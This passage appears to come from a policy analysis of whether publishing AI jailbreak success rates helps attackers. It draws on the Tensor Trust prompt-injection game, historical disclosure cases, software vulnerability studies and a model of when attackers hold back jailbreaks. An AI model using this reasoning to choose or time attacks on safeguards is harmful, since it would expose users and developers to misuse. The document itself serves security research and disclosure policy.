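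The formula also assumes that a failed attack is worth nothing to the attacker. Some attackers may want publicity, which even a failed attack can bring. If a failure is worth at least 2 to the attacker in the example, it covers the cost of trying, and no success rate, however low, will deter them.

Attackers can also misread a number. Someone who thinks anyone can buy a jailbreak for $58 will expect far too much. If the attacker in the example reads 30% but lacks the testers' skill and succeeds only 5% of the time, they lose 1.5 on average by attacking. Publication has made them worse off, but it has also exposed their victims to a 5% risk that they didn't face before.

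The argument about publishing depends most on the assumption that people run every test worth running. Trying a public jailbreak on four chatbots might take an evening, which is little enough effort for someone planning a serious crime. For anyone who still doesn't bother, a published rate can change what they do, even though they could easily have run the test themselves.

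## Whether attackers act on evidence that an attack works

The value-of-information model assumes that attackers who learn how well an attack works will act on that information. The most direct test would give people the success rate of a technique they already knew, then record what they did next. The closest existing test comes from an online game.

### Players who copied the attacks that beat them

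Researchers studying prompt injection released the browser game Tensor Trust in 2023. Each player guards a virtual bank account with written instructions to a language model and tries to break into other accounts by submitting text. If the model replies "access granted" and nothing else, the attacker takes 5% or 10% of the balance. Players can open a history of the attacks on their own account, which shows the full text of each attack, the model's reply, the result and the money lost.

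*What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed all 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. About 416,000 were attacks on other players, of which 7.9% succeeded. The rest were practice attacks, either on the player's own defence or in a test area.

Active players attack more and also get attacked more, so comparing one player with another would be misleading. Chen and colleagues therefore compared different texts for the same player at the same moment. Each time a player received a new attack text, the team selected up to five other texts that people had used against similar accounts in the previous 24 hours and that this player didn't receive then or in the following two weeks. They then checked which of the texts the player used against somebody else within a week.

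| What happened to the text | Cases | Share the player then used on somebody else |
|---|---|---|
| It broke the player's defence | 13,839 | 10.0% |
| It made the model leak the access code | 7,164 | 7.4% |
| It nearly worked | 9,621 | 1.0% |
| It failed | 215,205 | 0.72% |
| It never reached the player | 1,220,305 | 0.03% |

The gap between 10.0% and 0.03% arose because players who received a successful attack both had its full text and knew it had worked. Comparing successful with failed attacks is more useful for judging the effect of published rates, because players had the text either way. They reused successful attacks about 14 times as often as failed ones. Some of that difference could arise because better-written attacks both succeed more and are more appealing to copy, so Chen and colleagues also compared cases with the same text, defence and sender. In those cases, players reused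 about 2% of failed attacks, and success still raised the chance of reuse by 7.3 percentage points.

In a near-miss, the model began its reply with "access granted" but kept talking, so the game counted the attack as a failure. A research assistant who didn't know the purpose of the study read 104 of these replies and judged that 69% granted access and another 29% partly did. Players reused near-misses about as rarely as plain failures, which suggests that they cared whether the game counted an attack as a success. But a near-miss raised the chance that they would try a different text from the same family about as much as a success did. A tester's report that a jailbreak got partly harmful answers might similarly interest attackers in the general method.

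About 40% of players attacked somebody in the following week, with no detectable difference between those who had received a text that worked and those who had received one that failed. Among those who attacked, a text's success raised the chance that they used it by 31 percentage points. The effect was concentrated in the busiest players. It was 17.4 points for those who had made at least 50 attacks in the previous week and 0.4 points for those who had made none.

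The game gives little evidence about newcomers, because only 77 of the 3,244 players who attacked others had received an attack before making their first one. Six of those 77, about 8%, used a text they had received for their first attack. Nearly all the other players started attacking before the game had given them any evidence. The game also permitted and rewarded attacking, so it had few players like the people who would give up after one refusal or who fear the police, and those people matter most to the argument about publishing.

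The same records helped players defend themselves. After a break-in, only 27% of owners came back within a week. Of those who did, 78% changed their defence within the week and 45% used the attack on somebody else, with many doing both. After a player changed their defence, the success rate of similar attacks against it fell by 24.5 percentage points more than against other players. This estimate is based on the 203 break-ins with enough attacks before and after the change, and its plausible range is about 13 to 36 points.

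Break-ins probably prompted only a small part of this repair work. Players were 3.3 percentage points more likely to change their defence within a day of a successful attack than within a day of a failed one, so many of them must have been revising their defences all the time. A repair also protects only one account, so a player who copies the attack can still use it on others. In 23.2% of the successful attacks that made the model grant access directly, the attacker had received the text before first using it.

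This is fairly direct evidence about how attackers choose a method, but it differs from evidence about published rates in important ways. Each player could see a single result against their own defence, with the attack attached. A published rate summarises many attempts on somebody else's system, and the reader doesn't lose any money. The loss itself may have mattered, since a third of the players who reused an attack used it against the person who had sent it, perhaps among others. Chen and colleagues can't separate the effect of losing money from the effect of learning that the attack worked. They also don't know which players opened the attack history. The effect of success was 37 points among players who had been active in the hour before the attack arrived and 5 points among the rest. This fits the idea that people had to see the result to act on it, but active players also had more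 chances to attack.

### Japan's balloon bombs

In the Second World War, the United States tried to deny Japan the kind of evidence that Tensor Trust players get. After American planes bombed Tokyo and other cities in April 1942, the Japanese army developed hydrogen-filled paper balloons that could carry small bombs across the Pacific on high-altitude winds. It launched about 9,300 of them between 3 November 1944 and 20 April 1945.

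According to HistoryNet, Japanese officials expected 10% of the balloons to complete the journey, which was about right, since an estimated 1,000 did. People in North America documented only around 300 of them. The weapon worked, but the army couldn't see the results from Japan and had no way to measure how often it succeeded.

American newspapers reported the first balloon finds. The Associated Press carried a story about one in Montana in December 1944, and *Time* and *Newsweek* followed. The Office of Censorship, which ran a voluntary code for the press, had approved the early local stories, and its policy was not to ask national news organisations to withhold what local papers had already printed. But the army wanted no coverage, and in early January 1945 the office's head, Byron Price, gave in and asked editors and broadcasters to publish nothing more about the balloons. Almost all of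 them complied until May.

The balloons' existence was already public by then, but the silence could still hide whether they kept arriving and in what numbers, which is close to hiding a success rate.

In 1947 the *New York Times* attributed the failure of the Japanese balloon campaign to this silence. Brown (1988) makes the same case in *Analysis of Japanese Balloon Bombing of North America*, a paper for the US Air Force's staff college. He writes that Japanese commanders had heard of only one balloon reaching America, a harmless one, and that they took the lack of news as a sign of failure and abandoned the programme. He quotes the General Staff telling General Kusaba, who ran the programme, that "Americans could not keep their mouths closed this long".

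Brown took the quotation from a 1950 *Reader's Digest* article by W. H. Wilbur. HistoryNet identifies Wilbur as the general whose intelligence officers telephoned news organisations in January 1945 to ask for silence. He therefore had a personal reason to believe that the silence had worked, which makes the quotation less reliable.

American Heritage's *The Fu-go Project* (1982) quotes Kusaba as giving several reasons: air raids had intensified, many factories making parts had been destroyed, and "we were not informed about the effect" of the balloons. The article concludes that the news blackout was not the main cause, and points to American bombers destroying the hydrogen supply. Jackson's review *Fu-go* (*Naval War College Review*, 2016) mentions both the raids and the lack of feedback. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Balloon Bombs* says only that the apparent failure discouraged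 the Japanese.

The timing of the launches doesn't suggest that silence had a quick effect. The army launched about 1,200 balloons in December, 2,000 in January, and 2,500 in each of February and March. Almost 80% of the balloons went up in or after the month when the silence began. Launches fell to 400 in April, but Brown gives October to March as the best launching season, so the winds were about to become less useful anyway. The season could explain a pause, but not a decision to give up for good. Japan had surrendered by the following October, when the winds would have been right again.

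The balloons also had purposes that didn't depend on results. In NW Book Lovers' *A Curious History with Balloons* (2015), the historian Ross Coen says the Japanese knew they had practically no chance of destroying real targets. They hoped to terrify Americans and raise morale at home. When no reports of burning forests arrived, propagandists in Tokyo made some up. Brown describes a broadcast in February 1945 that claimed 500 casualties. Invented successes could raise morale almost as well as real ones, so the American silence did little to stop that. It was more effective at preventing panic, because Americans who hadn't heard of the balloons couldn't be frightened by them.

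Nobody can check these explanations against Japanese files, because officials destroyed the programme's records when Japan surrendered. *When History Has More to Say* (Coen, 2017) gives a good reason to be careful with the testimony that replaced them. After the war, the balloon's designers told American scientists that they had never seriously considered using it for biological warfare, and Coen's book accepted their claim. He later learned of a 1990 memoir by an army veterinarian who had developed a powder for the balloons to kill American cattle. The army's leaders had rejected it because they feared retaliation. Kusaba had also denied such plans, so his account of why the launches stopped may not be reliable.

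American newspapers' silence probably made the decision to stop the launches easier. But the factories had been bombed and the season was ending, so the launches would probably have stopped or dwindled that spring even if the newspapers had reported every landing.

It is also unclear whether accurate news reports would have encouraged Japan. An arrival rate of about 10% would have confirmed that the design worked, but the damage rate would have been close to zero, because the winds were strong enough only in winter, when the forests of the Northwest were wet or covered in snow. The most encouraging news would have been an accident in March 1945, when a balloon hit a power line and shut down the reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, which were making plutonium for the atomic bomb. American Heritage says it took three days to bring them back to full capacity.

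The case is moderately relevant to published success rates. The attackers already had the weapon but didn't know its success rate and couldn't test it themselves, like someone aiming a prompt injection at a company's private agent. But the case shows what attackers did without the rate, and too many other factors were involved to infer what they would have done with it.

### The deaths near Bly

The silence also kept Americans from learning about the danger. On 5 May 1945, Elsie Mitchell, who was pregnant, and five children from her husband's Sunday school were looking for a picnic spot near Bly, Oregon, when they found a balloon bomb. It exploded and killed all six. Nobody in the United States knew that the last launch had been two weeks earlier.

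An intelligence officer told reporters to describe the explosion as of "unknown origin". According to HistoryNet, this caused the kind of fear that the silence was meant to prevent. People rang a newspaper in Saint Paul, Minnesota, with rumours that secret bombs had wiped out parts of San Francisco, or that balloons full of poison gas were landing.

Some intelligence officials felt remorse, since a warning might have kept the group away from the bomb. The army began warning schools and civic clubs west of the Mississippi, and journalists asked why they still couldn't print what officials were reading aloud to children. Price now pressed for a public announcement. Admiral R. S. Edwards, the deputy chief of naval operations, objected that the news would "kill Americans". Price appealed to Edwards's superiors, and the army and navy issued a joint statement on 22 May. According to a U.S. Naval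 Institute article, the two departments had concluded that saving even one American life would outweigh anything the enemy gained from knowing that the balloons had landed.

In 1949 Congress compensated the families. According to American Heritage, the Senate Judiciary Committee said the armed services had known of the danger but had not warned civilians, "for what may have been valid reasons".

To stay safe, people needed to know that the balloons existed and that they shouldn't touch one, but they didn't need a success rate. The May statement gave them this information, and the censors kept asking newspapers not to report particular landing sites unless the War Department had released the information. A similar warning in January would have revealed to Japan that some balloons had arrived, which newspapers had already reported in December, but not how many or where.

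### Congressman May and the depth charges

Two years earlier, the US Navy had faced the opposite problem when a congressman told the press why an enemy's attacks were failing. In the summer of 1943, Andrew May, a Kentucky Democrat who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, toured the Pacific and received military briefings. Mental Floss' *Do Loose Lips Really Sink Ships?* recounts that he told a press conference afterwards that Americans needn't worry about their submarines, because the Japanese were setting their depth charges to explode too shallow.

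*The Congressman Who Accidentally Told Japan How to Sink American Submarines* (2026) reports that Japan's standard depth charge had two settings, 100 and 200 feet, because planners had older American submarines in mind. This was an error because the newer Balao class could dive to 400 feet.

*How a Congressman's press conference killed 800 US sailors*, from We Are The Mighty, reports that Vice Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the Pacific Fleet's submarines, estimated that May's remark had led to the loss of ten submarines and 800 men. MyBaseGuide quotes a bitter letter in which Lockwood told Edwards that May "would be pleased to know" the Japanese now set their depth charges deeper.

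The Japanese did start setting their depth charges deeper, but Historic Mysteries notes that no surviving evidence connects the change to May. They may have worked out the problem for themselves. MyBaseGuide cites a report by the Pacific submarine fleet that Japan never learned how deep the American boats could go. May could still have helped them, because a hint to go deeper would have been useful even without an exact figure.

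War History Online's *The May Incident of June 1943* suggests another explanation, a new Japanese depth charge that could explode at almost 475 feet. It sank at 10 feet per second, compared with 6 for the old one, so it could reach a submarine at 360 feet in 36 seconds instead of a minute. Regardless of what May had told the newspapers, a captain would have had much less time to get out of the way.

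Lockwood's figure is therefore a commander's estimate of losses whose cause is disputed, and shouldn't count as a measured effect of disclosure. The case is also only weak evidence about success rates, because May revealed why the depth charges missed. If he had said only that most of them missed, Japanese crews would have learned that something was wrong, but not what to change. The nearest equivalent in an AI test report is a sentence explaining why an attack had a low success rate, which could easily help an attacker more than the rate itself.

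### Tales of easy money

The game and the two wartime cases can't show whether encouraging numbers attract new attackers. *A Profitless Endeavor*, a 2008 paper by Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio of Microsoft Research, argues that they do in phishing, where criminals send fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords or bank details.

Herley and Florêncio compared phishers to fishing boats sharing the same waters. Phishing takes little skill and anyone can start, but the supply of victims is limited, so each newcomer leaves less for the others. People keep joining until the average phisher earns no more than they could doing something else. On this view, a huge volume of phishing is a sign that phishing pays badly. Herley and Florêncio thought that popular estimates of phishing losses were far too high, and that repeating them made the problem worse by steadily drawing in new phishers.

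Suppose phishers take $10 million a year in total, and each could earn $20,000 in another job. People stop joining when there are 500 phishers, since $10 million ÷ 500 = $20,000. If a widely quoted estimate puts the total at $50 million and everyone believes it, the number of phishers could rise to as many as 2,500, who would earn an average of $4,000 each. This invented example shows how a false estimate can hurt the criminals who believe it and still expose the public to many more attacks. Disappointed phishers would eventually leave, but new ones would replace them for as long as the estimate circulated.

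This argument addresses recruitment, so it is more relevant than the Tensor Trust study to people who haven't yet attacked anyone. But it is an economic argument about what newcomers believe, and it includes no observations of people who took up phishing after reading an estimate. An income estimate is also more tempting than a success rate, because a jailbreak that works 60% of the time may earn its user nothing. The closest equivalent in AI testing is probably the headline about a nuclear bomb for 58 dollars, which made a serious crime sound cheap and easy. If Herley and Florêncio are right, testers have good reason to correct exaggerated versions of their results quickly, because an exaggeration can attract people whom the accurate figure would not.

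### Saving a jailbreak for later

An attacker who is confident that a jailbreak works may still wait to use it. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* gives a simple model of this choice. Using the jailbreak now makes it easier for the developer to discover and block, while saving it could let the attacker use it on a more capable future model that could do more harmful work.

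Let h be the jailbreak's half-life, the number of months after which it has a 50% chance of still working. Let τ be the number of months in which AI capabilities double. The essay assumes that each doubling adds one unit to what the jailbreak is worth, so the expected value of waiting Δ months is

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ).

The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the second is what it would then be worth. The attacker gets the most value by waiting h/ln 2 − τ months, or by using the jailbreak immediately if that number is negative.

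The essay uses a current doubling time of 4.3 months, from measurements by the AI evaluator METR. If a jailbreak's half-life is a year, the attacker's best delay before using it is about 13 months. By then the jailbreak has only a 47% chance of still working, but it is worth about four times as much if it does, so waiting nearly doubles its expected value. If the half-life is three months, the attacker gains almost nothing by waiting.

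The model implies that tests of publicly known jailbreaks may make safeguards look stronger than they are, since attackers may be holding back their best attacks. The essay also suggests that some skilled groups haven't bothered with jailbreaks because current AI models are too weak for their purposes. A high success rate wouldn't interest such a group until the AI models became more useful to it.

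Attackers could use published rates to estimate how long jailbreaks last, which could affect when they attack. FAR.AI's report that an old public jailbreak still worked on a model's successor would suggest a long half-life, which is a reason to wait. A series of falling rates would be a reason to use a private jailbreak soon. In the timing model, an attacker who lowered their estimate of the half-life from a year to three months would go from waiting 13 months to attacking almost immediately, though against a less capable system.

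This calculation is the least direct evidence on whether published rates change behaviour, because it assumes an ideally patient attacker. The essay calls it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, much as others stockpile software exploits, but it doesn't document a case. Many attackers would have reasons to act before the time the formula gives. A criminal may need money this month, and an armed group with an attack already planned is unlikely to postpone it for a year in the hope of better answers from a chatbot.

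## What happened to attacks after software flaws were publicised

Software security has far more data than AI on what attackers do after a weakness becomes public. Each disclosed flaw gets a standard identifier and a publication date, and sensors on networks around the world record attempts to exploit it. Most disclosures describe the flaw, which gives attackers more information than a success rate would, so publishing a success rate alone should usually have a smaller effect.

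### Alerts from 960 firms

Someone who finds a software flaw can announce it to everyone at once, which is called full disclosure. Under limited disclosure, they first tell the software's maker or a coordinating body, and the public learns later. Full disclosure lets users take precautions immediately, but attackers may have time to act before a patch exists.

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared attacks on flaws disclosed in these two ways. In an article for LSE Business Review, they report using 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. These systems raise an alert when network traffic looks like a known attack. According to a seminar summary by Bhattacharya, the firms were clients of one security provider and the alerts dated from 2006 and 2007. Mitra and Ransbotham matched the alerts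 to descriptions of the flaws in a national database. They then modelled how fast attacks spread from firm to firm, the daily risk that a firm not yet attacked would be attacked, and the number of attacks.

Attacks started sooner, spread faster and reached more firms after full disclosure than after limited disclosure. They also ended sooner, and the total was about the same. An earlier paper on 960 clients of a US security provider, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, found slightly fewer attacks after immediate disclosure. Mitra and Ransbotham say attacks ended sooner because attackers move on when an attack stops working, which suggests that full disclosure speeds up defences too. They don't conclude that limited disclosure is better.

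Full disclosure had a larger effect when people were reporting many flaws at once. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may deliberately focus on busy periods, when security staff have too much to deal with.

The flaws in both groups became public, so the study doesn't compare disclosure with silence. The people who found the flaws chose how to disclose them, and may have gone public at once when the maker had ignored them or when a flaw was especially easy to exploit. The database wouldn't necessarily show this. Alerts record attempts rather than break-ins, so the damage could have changed even if the number of alerts didn't.

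### Eighteen flaws that attackers found first

Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, found much larger increases after disclosure. They studied zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before the public knows about it. Using data from the security company Symantec, they listed malicious files linked to known flaws and searched the download records of 11 million computers to see when each file first appeared. Attackers had exploited 18 of the flaws before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

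Part of that rise may come from a change in what Bilge and Dumitras counted, from downloads of the malicious files before disclosure to detections by antivirus software afterwards. Antivirus companies write new detection rules once they learn of a flaw, so they become better at noticing attacks. Small starting numbers can also make the increase look large. Going from three attacks to 3,000, for example, is a thousandfold increase. The starting numbers were often small, with 15 of the 18 flaws affecting fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers before disclosure.

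Bilge and Dumitras could study only flaws that attackers had already used, so their results are little evidence about flaws that attackers had overlooked. The flaws they studied resemble a jailbreak that a few people use before a test report makes it more widely known.

The number of different malicious files exploiting these flaws also rose, by a factor of 183 to 85,000. Bilge and Dumitras doubt that criminals repackaging the same files could explain the whole increase. They think it more likely that other criminals were reusing "field-proven exploits", much as Tensor Trust players reused prompts that had beaten them. But those criminals would have acquired a working exploit and the evidence that it worked at the same time.

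Attackers may also act early because they expect a disclosure. In 2011 somebody sent 15 organisations the file used to attack the security company RSA, in the two weeks before the flaw it exploited became public. Bilge and Dumitras interpret this as an attempt to use the flaw as much as possible before anyone patched it. A before-and-after comparison would count those attacks as happening without disclosure, even if the attackers acted because they expected it.

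### Fourteen decoy computers

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users, so almost any traffic they receive is suspicious. The researchers recorded traffic to 14 honeypots during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003, then searched the recordings for attacks on 328 flaws picked at random from a public database. At any given time, each flaw was secret, published without a patch, or patched.

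In outline, their model of the number of attacks on a flaw is

attacks = N × m × F × κ,

where N is the number of potential attackers, m is the share who know about the flaw, F is the share of those who would profit from attacking, and κ is the number of attacks each can launch. Publication raises m. It can raise F by making attack tools easier to get, or lower F by prompting users to protect themselves. Arora and colleagues accept that theory can't settle which effect is larger. A success rate for a technique that attackers already know would leave m alone and work through F, by changing what they expect to gain.

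Their estimates vary a great deal with the method. The table gives the change in attacks per computer per day.

| Method | Publishing a secret flaw | Patching a published flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing changes between periods, as published | +0.74 | −0.48 |
| The same comparison with an arithmetic error corrected | about +0.25 | about 0 |
| Regression comparing each flaw with itself over time | +0.11 | +0.17 |

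The error is that Arora and colleagues entered a fall of 1.96 attacks a day as a rise. Attacks on published flaws averaged 2.24 a day in the third period and 0.28 in the fourth. After the correction, the remaining effect of publishing comes entirely from a fall in attacks on secret flaws between the first two periods. A further model, which allows for the time since publication and patching, implies that patching a published flaw prevents about 31 attacks a day, but unpatched published flaws averaged only 0.45 attacks a day in the data.

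The unstable estimates are not surprising, since only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks and a few busy weeks could change the results. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation, and the team had no measure of damage.

The honeypot records suggest that the content of a disclosure matters. The first attack came an average of 40 days after publication when there was no patch, but 16 days when a patch came out at the same time. Arora and colleagues conclude that attackers learn from patches how to exploit the flaws they fix, then attack people who haven't installed them. They also cite a 2005 study by Arora, Telang and others that found early disclosure made vendors release patches sooner. Publication could therefore bring forward both the attacks and the defence against them, which is roughly what Mitra and Ransbotham found.

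### Twice as many disclosures

A sudden increase in disclosures in 2026 provided another test. In April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 of these firms with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's rules barred from using the model.

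The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms, each publishing about 36 more flaws per month. Mosk found no evidence that the number of exploited flaws also rose, as would be expected if every published flaw attracted its share of attackers. The share of published flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points from a starting rate of 1.4%. Most of the fall was in flaws that attackers were already using when the firms disclosed them, which suggests that the model was finding flaws that attackers hadn't found.

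The comparison with Chinese firms is imperfect because evidence of attacks on their products appears much later. Among earlier flaws that attackers exploited, the median time from publication to the first evidence of an attack was 175 days for Chinese firms and zero days for Glasswing firms. A one-month window therefore misses most attacks on Chinese products. Mosk found a similar proportional fall over three months when comparing the Glasswing firms with large non-Chinese firms, which makes the result more credible. The result still covers only a few months, and attackers may return to some of these flaws later.

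The firms also kept fixing reported flaws as quickly as before. A similar surge in reports might have had a different outcome if nobody could have fixed the weaknesses.

### Most known flaws go unused

*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that the 2026 count of recorded software flaws had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. According to the security firm VulnCheck, the share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, which would be about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws.

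Mosk's data give a similar rate. Of 103,229 flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026, attackers had exploited 1,624 by late October 2026, or about 1.6%. The rate depends on what counts as exploitation and how long people keep looking, and recent flaws have had less time to attract an attack. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) used network sensors that pick up attempted attacks, and found attempts on 6.4% of all published flaws between July 2016 and December 2022. On all of these measures, attackers target fewer than one in ten published flaws.

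People who favour publishing can point out that a public description of a flaw rarely leads to an attack, and that even public instructions often don't. About 4.5% of the flaws in Mosk's data had public exploit code, nearly three times the share that attackers were known to have exploited. If working code so often fails to prompt an attack, publishing a success rate for a known technique should prompt one even less often.

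People who favour withholding can also cite these figures. If attackers use only 1.4% of flaws, someone picking at random would go through about 70 before reaching one that attackers use, so knowing which to pick is valuable. This is an example of the search problem Bostrom describes, with 100,000 flaws to search through in one year.

However, a flaw that attackers don't use may still be exploitable. Jiang, Oo and colleagues (2025), in *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules*, cite a model by Allodi, Massacci and Williams in which the fixed cost of developing an exploit limits how many flaws mass attackers target. An attacker with one reliable exploit may have little reason to develop another. In that case, better information about which flaws to choose could make attacks more successful without making them more numerous. It could also lead attackers to a flaw they would otherwise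 have ignored, harming the people exposed to it even if the total number of attacks stays the same.

The cost of developing exploits may be falling, too. Jiang and colleagues cite OpenAI's figures from an automated search for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. In a controlled setting, each working exploit cost an average of $359 in usage fees to develop, or $1,279 including the rest of the process. If attackers could develop exploits that cheaply, they could use many more of the flaws they already know about.

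### Public lists of what attackers use

Two free public services help defenders decide which flaws to fix first. Both summarise attackers' activity without explaining how to carry out an attack, so in software they are the closest parallel to a published success rate.

| | Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) | Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV) |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency |
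| What it reports | The probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days | Flaws that attackers have already exploited |
| Coverage | Every flaw with a standard identifier | 1,726 entries in a 2026 count |
| Timing | New scores every day | An entry after evidence of exploitation |

EPSS scores run from 0 to 1. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), the model's inputs include a flaw's age, its severity, online mentions, the company whose product it affects and whether exploit code is public. Anyone can download the scores, but FIRST doesn't share the underlying data or the model. The disclosure is therefore coarse in a sense, although it includes a separate score for every named flaw.

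Neither EPSS nor KEV reports how often attacks succeed. A flaw that thousands of people try without success could get a high EPSS score, and a KEV entry shows that attackers have used a flaw but gives no success rate. An attacker would still learn which flaws other attackers found worth trying, which may be just as useful as a success rate.

The publishers' reason is that defenders can't fix everything. *Assessing vulnerability risks*, guidance from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, says that not every system has the resources for the workload, and presents scoring systems as a way to set priorities. CISA says its catalogue exists to help every organisation "keep pace with threat activity", in a description reproduced in GCVE's *KEV catalogs*. In June 2026 CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer lower-risk ones. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding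 Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* says one reason was that AI had increased the number of flaws people find and shortened the time available to fix them.

Attackers could also use public lists of exploited flaws, such as CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, to choose their targets. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 9* found that 98.3% of organisations had detected at least one KEV flaw on their networks, so an attacker who worked through the catalogue could expect to find victims. But about 94% of the flaws with reliable evidence of exploitation weren't in the catalogue, so attackers evidently find most of the flaws they use without it.

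### Do attackers read the lists?

Jones reported in *The Register* on research suggesting that attackers monitor lists of exploited flaws such as CISA's KEV catalogue. The security firm GreyNoise found that ransomware criminals used 28% of the flaws in the catalogue in 2024. Jones thought it logical that attackers would find the catalogue useful, since it shows which flaws others have exploited and usually links to documents explaining how the exploits work. But CISA lists flaws because criminals exploit them, so the overlap would exist even if no criminal had read the catalogue.

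Comparing attacks before and after a listing would be more informative, but the dates are unreliable. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) collected dates for when attackers began exploiting various flaws and found that 2,401 of them were only the dates when a catalogue had listed the flaw. Attacks had often started years earlier. Catalogues also add flaws in large batches. CISA, for example, listed 287 on its catalogue's first day in November 2021. Without knowing when attacks began, researchers can't tell whether a listing increased them.

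*SIPHON* (2017), a study of decoy devices, came closer to measuring the effect of a public list of targets. It counted connections to the decoys before and after they appeared on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected equipment. Connections surged in the first week after listing and rose more slowly in the second. The team inferred that attackers act on new listings immediately. But not every connection is an attack. Shodan also usually takes a week or two to list a new address, so the "before" figures came from the devices' first days online, and other scanners would have had more time to find them by the later weeks even without the listing.

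Jiang and colleagues simulated defenders who announce a rule for which flaws to patch first, and an attacker who sees the rule before deciding which exploits to develop. At one level of development cost, which of two rules worked better depended on how widely the attacker thought defenders had adopted them, and the better rule changed at about 43% adoption. If attackers read the lists this carefully, publishing them could change the behaviour they are supposed to describe. However, Jiang and colleagues chose the costs themselves, and say that finding out how often this happens would take evidence on how real attackers respond.

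A change to the EPSS model could provide some of that evidence. FIRST has released several versions, and a new version can change a flaw's score when nothing about the flaw has changed. Researchers could check whether attackers then moved towards the flaws whose scores had risen. They would also have to track who had patched, because defenders read the scores too.

### Numbers, instructions and AI models

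The disclosure studies can't separate the effect of publishing a number from the effect of the technical details published with it. Full disclosure reveals that a flaw exists and how it works, and sometimes includes exploit code. KEV entries include links. EPSS scores are bare numbers, but there seems to be no study of what attackers do with them. The increases in attacks reported by Bilge and Dumitras and by Arora and colleagues therefore don't show what would happen if a tester published only a success rate.

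Publication could have a smaller effect on attacks against hosted AI models than on attacks against software, because attackers get no patch to study when a company changes a hosted model's safeguards. The attacks that Arora and colleagues attribute to patches may therefore have no equivalent. The effect could be larger for downloaded models, because the improved defences that apparently ended attacks sooner in Mitra and Ransbotham's study don't reach copies that people already have.

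A success rate could also matter more for an AI model than for software. A software exploit often works reliably on any computer with the right unpatched version, so the attacker mainly needs to find such a computer, whereas a jailbreak may take many tries. Attackers exploit 1.4% of software flaws, but people may use a much larger share of known jailbreaks because copying a jailbreak is easier than writing a software exploit.

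Outsiders don't have the data needed to find out. Independent security firms can watch attacks on software across thousands of networks, but attempts to jailbreak a hosted model appear mainly in its developer's records. If the four companies in FAR.AI's ranking shared their counts of suspected jailbreak attempts from the weeks before and after the ranking's launch, researchers could see whether attempts on Grok 4.5 rose more than attempts on the other models.

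## What defenders gain from published numbers

Defenders, like attackers, benefit from a success rate only if it changes what they do. Publishing it helps them only if they couldn't have learned it privately. Developers, buyers, users, regulators and researchers make different decisions, though people who favour publishing often speak of them all as "defenders".

| Who | What a rate could change | Would a private report do? |
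|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which weakness to fix first | Yes, unless the developer ignores it |
| Buyer | Which model to choose, and whether to add safeguards | Perhaps for a large customer, but small ones are unlikely to get one |
| User | Whether to trust an AI agent with email or payments | No, but a public warning without a rate might |
| Regulator | Whether to demand a fix or set a minimum standard | Yes, if it has the power to act |
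| Researcher | Which attacks and defences to study | Partly, but outsiders couldn't check the result |

Developers need publication least. To repair a model, they need the prompts and answers, which a private report can include, rather than the success rate alone. Users mostly need a warning, as people near Bly did. Someone deciding whether to let an AI agent read their email should know that strangers can hide instructions in messages, but will probably make the same decision whether the attack works 3% or 5% of the time.

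Companies deciding whether to buy a defense have the most to gain from published success rates. Suppose a company expects 100 attacks a year on its AI system, each success would cost it $1,000, and a filter that stops them all costs $20,000 a year. The filter is worth buying only if more than 20% of attacks succeed. A company that had assumed a lower rate would save $10,000 a year by learning that the rate is 30%. Knowing whether the rate is 30% or 35% wouldn't change its decision, so a rough figure would be enough. But if the published rate is 30% and the true rate is 6%, the company wastes $14,000 a year on the filter.

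### When rates are comparable

Researchers have known for years that published attack success rates can be too high. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) cites the 2024 StrongREJECT paper by Souly and colleagues, which argued that unreliable judges can inflate the rates. HarmBench, a benchmark also from 2024, gave researchers a shared set of requests and judges. In 2026, Nguyen and colleagues still saw a near-perfect score fall sharply under a stricter judge.

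In January 2026, Chouldechova and colleagues wrote that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each measures it accurately. They liken breaking the first condition to a drug trial that compares three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another, which would be unfair even with more patients.

A large study tried each of 17 jailbreaks about 50 times per request, but tried the unaltered requests only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same unaltered requests 50 times each to one of the safest models in that study, with its randomness turned up, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak had scored 88%, and many of the others less than 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a reader of the original study could easily have mistaken the effect of repetition for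 a powerful method.

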